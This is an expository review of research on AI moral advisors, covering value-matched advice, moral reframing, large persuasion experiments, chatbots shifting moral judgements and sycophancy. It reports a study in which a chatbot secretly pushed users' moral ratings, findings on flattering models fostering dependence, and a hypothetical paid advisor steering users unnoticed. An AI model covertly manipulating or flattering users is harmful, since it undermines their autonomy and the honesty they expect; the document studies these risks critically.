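Another possible explanation is that participants often picked an advisor that agreed with them. The researchers never asked participants what they would do. They inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire, but someone can score high on benevolence and still want to stay at home that evening. Only one of the three advisors would have agreed with that person, whereas people who wanted to go to the party had two to choose from and may have split their choices between them. The two advisors that recommended the inferred decision together received 60 per cent of the choices.

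Neither kind of match seems to have mattered much. Participants chose one of the two advisors that matched the decision 60 per cent of the time, and one of the two that matched the reasons 71 per cent of the time. Random choice would have produced 67 per cent in both cases. The reasons may also have been hard to tell apart. When other people compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.0 out of 5 on average.

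A third explanation is that some participants may simply have enjoyed hearing that a self-interested choice was also kind. About 88 per cent of participants ranked benevolence and universalism above achievement and power, so in half the dilemmas the reasons-only advisor usually recommended the more self-interested option and justified it unselfishly. For example, it told people to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could press for better conduct from inside. Participants preferred this advisor more strongly in these dilemmas than in the others.

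Whichever explanation is right, the replies show that a profile does not determine a decision. Different traditions can share a profile, and here a single value supports opposite verdicts. Benevolence could be a reason for the woman to go home to her father, or to take the job and pay for good care so that resentment doesn't spoil her visits. A passage headed "benevolence" therefore has to explain how the value leads to the recommendation. In Maya's case, the argument for staying at home depends on the claim that the user would be poor company, which the user can judge better than any chatbot.

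### From asking to delegating

Participants then considered the same three advisors for new tasks, such as answering a friend they had hurt, dividing $1,000 among charities or choosing between job applicants. This time they did not see what the advisors would say, and they could refuse all three. The preference for the reasons-only advisor disappeared. Among participants who still chose an advisor, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the reasons-only advisor towards the fully matched one, though no advisor was reliably ahead. Both the tasks and the available information had changed, so the experiment cannot show that greater autonomy caused the shift.

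Participants refused every advisor in 12 per cent of cases when choosing one to consult, 27 per cent when choosing one to draft a message, and 38 per cent when choosing one to act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both involved the same six tasks.

People with strong priorities were also more reluctant to accept a draft. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by the gap between their scores for the competing values. The third with the widest gaps refused a draft 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the narrowest. People with clear priorities are the easiest for an advisor to match, but they were the least likely to want its help with a draft.

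### How often everyday dilemmas set opposite values against each other

Park and colleagues needed dilemmas in which two opposed values clearly favoured different options. They started with 200 dilemmas from *MoReBench* in which someone asks an AI for advice. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 read each one, together with an expert's description of the conflict, and named the Schwartz value behind each option. The table shows how many dilemmas remained after each filter.

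| Filter | Dilemmas left |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Both models place the options on opposite sides of the same axis | 39 |
| Both models name the same two values | 37 |
| Both models rate the values a close fit to the conflict | 25 |
| Both models consider the dilemma an everyday one on which reasonable people could disagree | 18 |

Between 20 and 30 per cent is a better estimate than 9 per cent for the share of everyday dilemmas in this collection that involve opposed values. GPT-5.5 found opposed values in 57 of the 200 dilemmas and Claude in 49, and the two models agreed on 39. The 9 per cent figure is lower because it also reflects two later filters. The first tests how well the labels fit, and the second has nothing to do with Schwartz's circle.

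Most of the other dilemmas involved values from neighbouring parts of the circle, most often benevolence and security, as when caring for one person threatens a family's stability. An advisor that treated every dilemma as a conflict between opposing values would misdescribe most of this collection. The woman's choice between her father and her career is such a conflict, but her disagreement with her brother over who visits on which weekend is not, because both can appeal to benevolence.

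### Arguments from the listener's own values

An advisor that knows a user's values can also use them to persuade her. Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's values, which may differ from the speaker's own. For example, a campaigner might present a climate policy to conservatives as a way to keep nature pure.

The technique can work in conversation. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* describes a field experiment in which 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England listened for the moral values of 1,034 voters and adapted their appeals to those values. The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed voters' policy attitudes.

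Written messages have given weaker results. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people. Messages that matched a person's own top moral value modestly increased climate concern and support for climate policies. When the researchers assumed the wrong top value, the messages backfired among moderates and conservatives. Most liberals and conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. *Green and Good?*, an experiment with 715 Americans, found no benefit from matching messages to people's moral foundations, but people judged mismatched messages less effective. A designer who guesses a user's values from her politics or religion may therefore do worse than one who doesn't attempt matching.

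Language models make this kind of tailoring easy. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's profiles, including their moral foundations, influenced them more than untailored ones. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss transgender rights with Americans in terms of each person's own morals, and support increased. The increase alone does not show that the moral matching was responsible, since a patient conversation might have worked without it.

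The largest experiments suggest that training and prompting add more to a model's persuasive power than matching does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent and better prompts by up to 27 per cent, both more than personalization did. These methods worked by having the model supply more information, and where they made it more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. If personal advice works the same way, an advisor that knows the woman values benevolence is less of a risk to her than one that gives her a flood of doubtful facts about care homes.

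Shared values also accompany persuasion between people. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, used Schwartz's nineteen values to study a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and reward anyone who changes it. Successful commenters tended to share the poster's values at the start, and the two expressed more similar values as the conversation went on, without having to depart far from the values they usually expressed. But the later similarity may result from persuasion rather than cause it, because people who have just changed their minds may start to talk like the person who convinced them.

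### How chatbots change moral judgements

A chatbot can influence moral judgements without knowing anything about the user's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot secretly tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

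| Direction of persuasion | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The immediate effect looks real, but whether it lasts is less certain. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. Teng and colleagues found no such drift straight after the harmless conversations, but over the next two weeks, ratings that had started above 5 fell after those conversations too. Part of the lasting leniency may therefore be ordinary drift. The title also overstates the result, because the experiment measured judgements of particular acts, not general values. The effects on how much punishment people thought the offenders deserved were inconsistent.

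Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the influence, though asking them directly would have been a better test.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, come closer to testing advice from a named tradition. They programmed one chatbot with deontological, or rule-based, principles and another with utilitarian ones. In the first study, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two chatbots. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so the theories disagree about it. In the other ten, the harm does too little good, and both theories reject it. The standard calculation turns a person's verdicts into two scores:

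utilitarian score = share of harmful acts rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they disagree

deontological score = share rejected when they disagree / (1 − utilitarian score)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that utilitarianism and deontology agree on and six of the ten they disagree on. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her deontological score is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. If she later rejects only three of the disputed acts, the scores become 0.6 and 0.75. By these measures, her concern for outcomes has doubled and her resistance to causing harm has fallen slightly.

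Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological score and 0.98 in utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

A second study, with 274 Americans, suggests that the influence can spread to subjects the chatbot never mentioned. After discussing the dilemmas, participants considered 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological scores, reduced their willingness to vote for each policy. The policies come from both left and right, and the researchers think that rule-based reasoning makes people wary of approving any change that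 might involve doing something wrong. The estimates cover only the effect that came through changes in the scores. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

The reasons an advisor gives may matter less than these experiments imply. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a tram that would otherwise kill five people. When ChatGPT argued for pushing him, 70 per cent agreed that it was right, compared with 27 per cent when it argued against. When ChatGPT gave its advice without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. The researchers suspect that people in a dilemma welcome any way out. The experiment dates from 2023, and participants could read the advice but not question it.

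Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that language models' advice on everyday dilemmas was as persuasive as human advice, even though people rated human advisors as more trustworthy. In another of their experiments, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Designers worried about undue influence should therefore pay at least as much attention to whether the advisor gives a verdict as to which values it cites.

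### Understanding or flattery

An advisor that starts from the woman's own values can still help her. She can judge an argument more easily if she accepts its premise, and she does not have to defend caring about her career first. The canvassers' results suggest that people respond well to someone who has listened to them.

But people also respond well to flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a flattering model more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed, perhaps partly because the flattering model mentioned the other person less often. An advisor could tell the woman how devoted she is without asking what her brother gave up over the past three years. High satisfaction ratings would not reveal this fault, and selecting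 advisors by their ratings might make it more common.

Manipulation is a different risk because it requires an advisor that is working towards a particular decision. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would appeal to conservative values to win over conservatives, and those who objected were concerned about their own integrity. A language model won't object on these grounds unless its developer trains it to. If a care company paid for the advisor, the advisor could argue for paid care by appealing to benevolence with one user and to self-direction with another, and neither user would see the other's version.

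According to *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, moral arguments can also make people see an issue in more moral terms and so become less willing to compromise. That could make it harder for a brother and sister to agree on a rota.

One safeguard is to have the advisor argue from each value in both directions, as in Park and colleagues' replies. Using benevolence, the advisor would give the woman the best case for going home and the best case for taking the job. This makes it harder for the advisor to flatter her or steer her unnoticed, but advice based on her values may still entrench them.

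### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared advice from named traditions with advice organized by value dimension among people facing a decision. Park and colleagues tested only values, and Lyu and colleagues tested only two ethical theories, one at a time. Neither experiment included a Confucian or Catholic advisor, or an advisor that presented several perspectives together.

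Research on trust suggests that the choice of tradition would matter. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people expect AI advisors to be more utilitarian than human ones, and trust them less when they are utilitarian. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Trust is therefore a poor measure of influence, and a comparison of the two designs would have to record both.

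In a useful experiment, researchers would ask people what they intend to do, then randomly assign them advice organized by tradition or by value, with the same facts and length. Afterwards, they would test whether participants could explain the case against their own decision, and some weeks later ask whether they still stood by that decision. Some participants could also read identical passages under different headings, such as "Confucianism" and "tradition", to show how much of the effect comes from the name.
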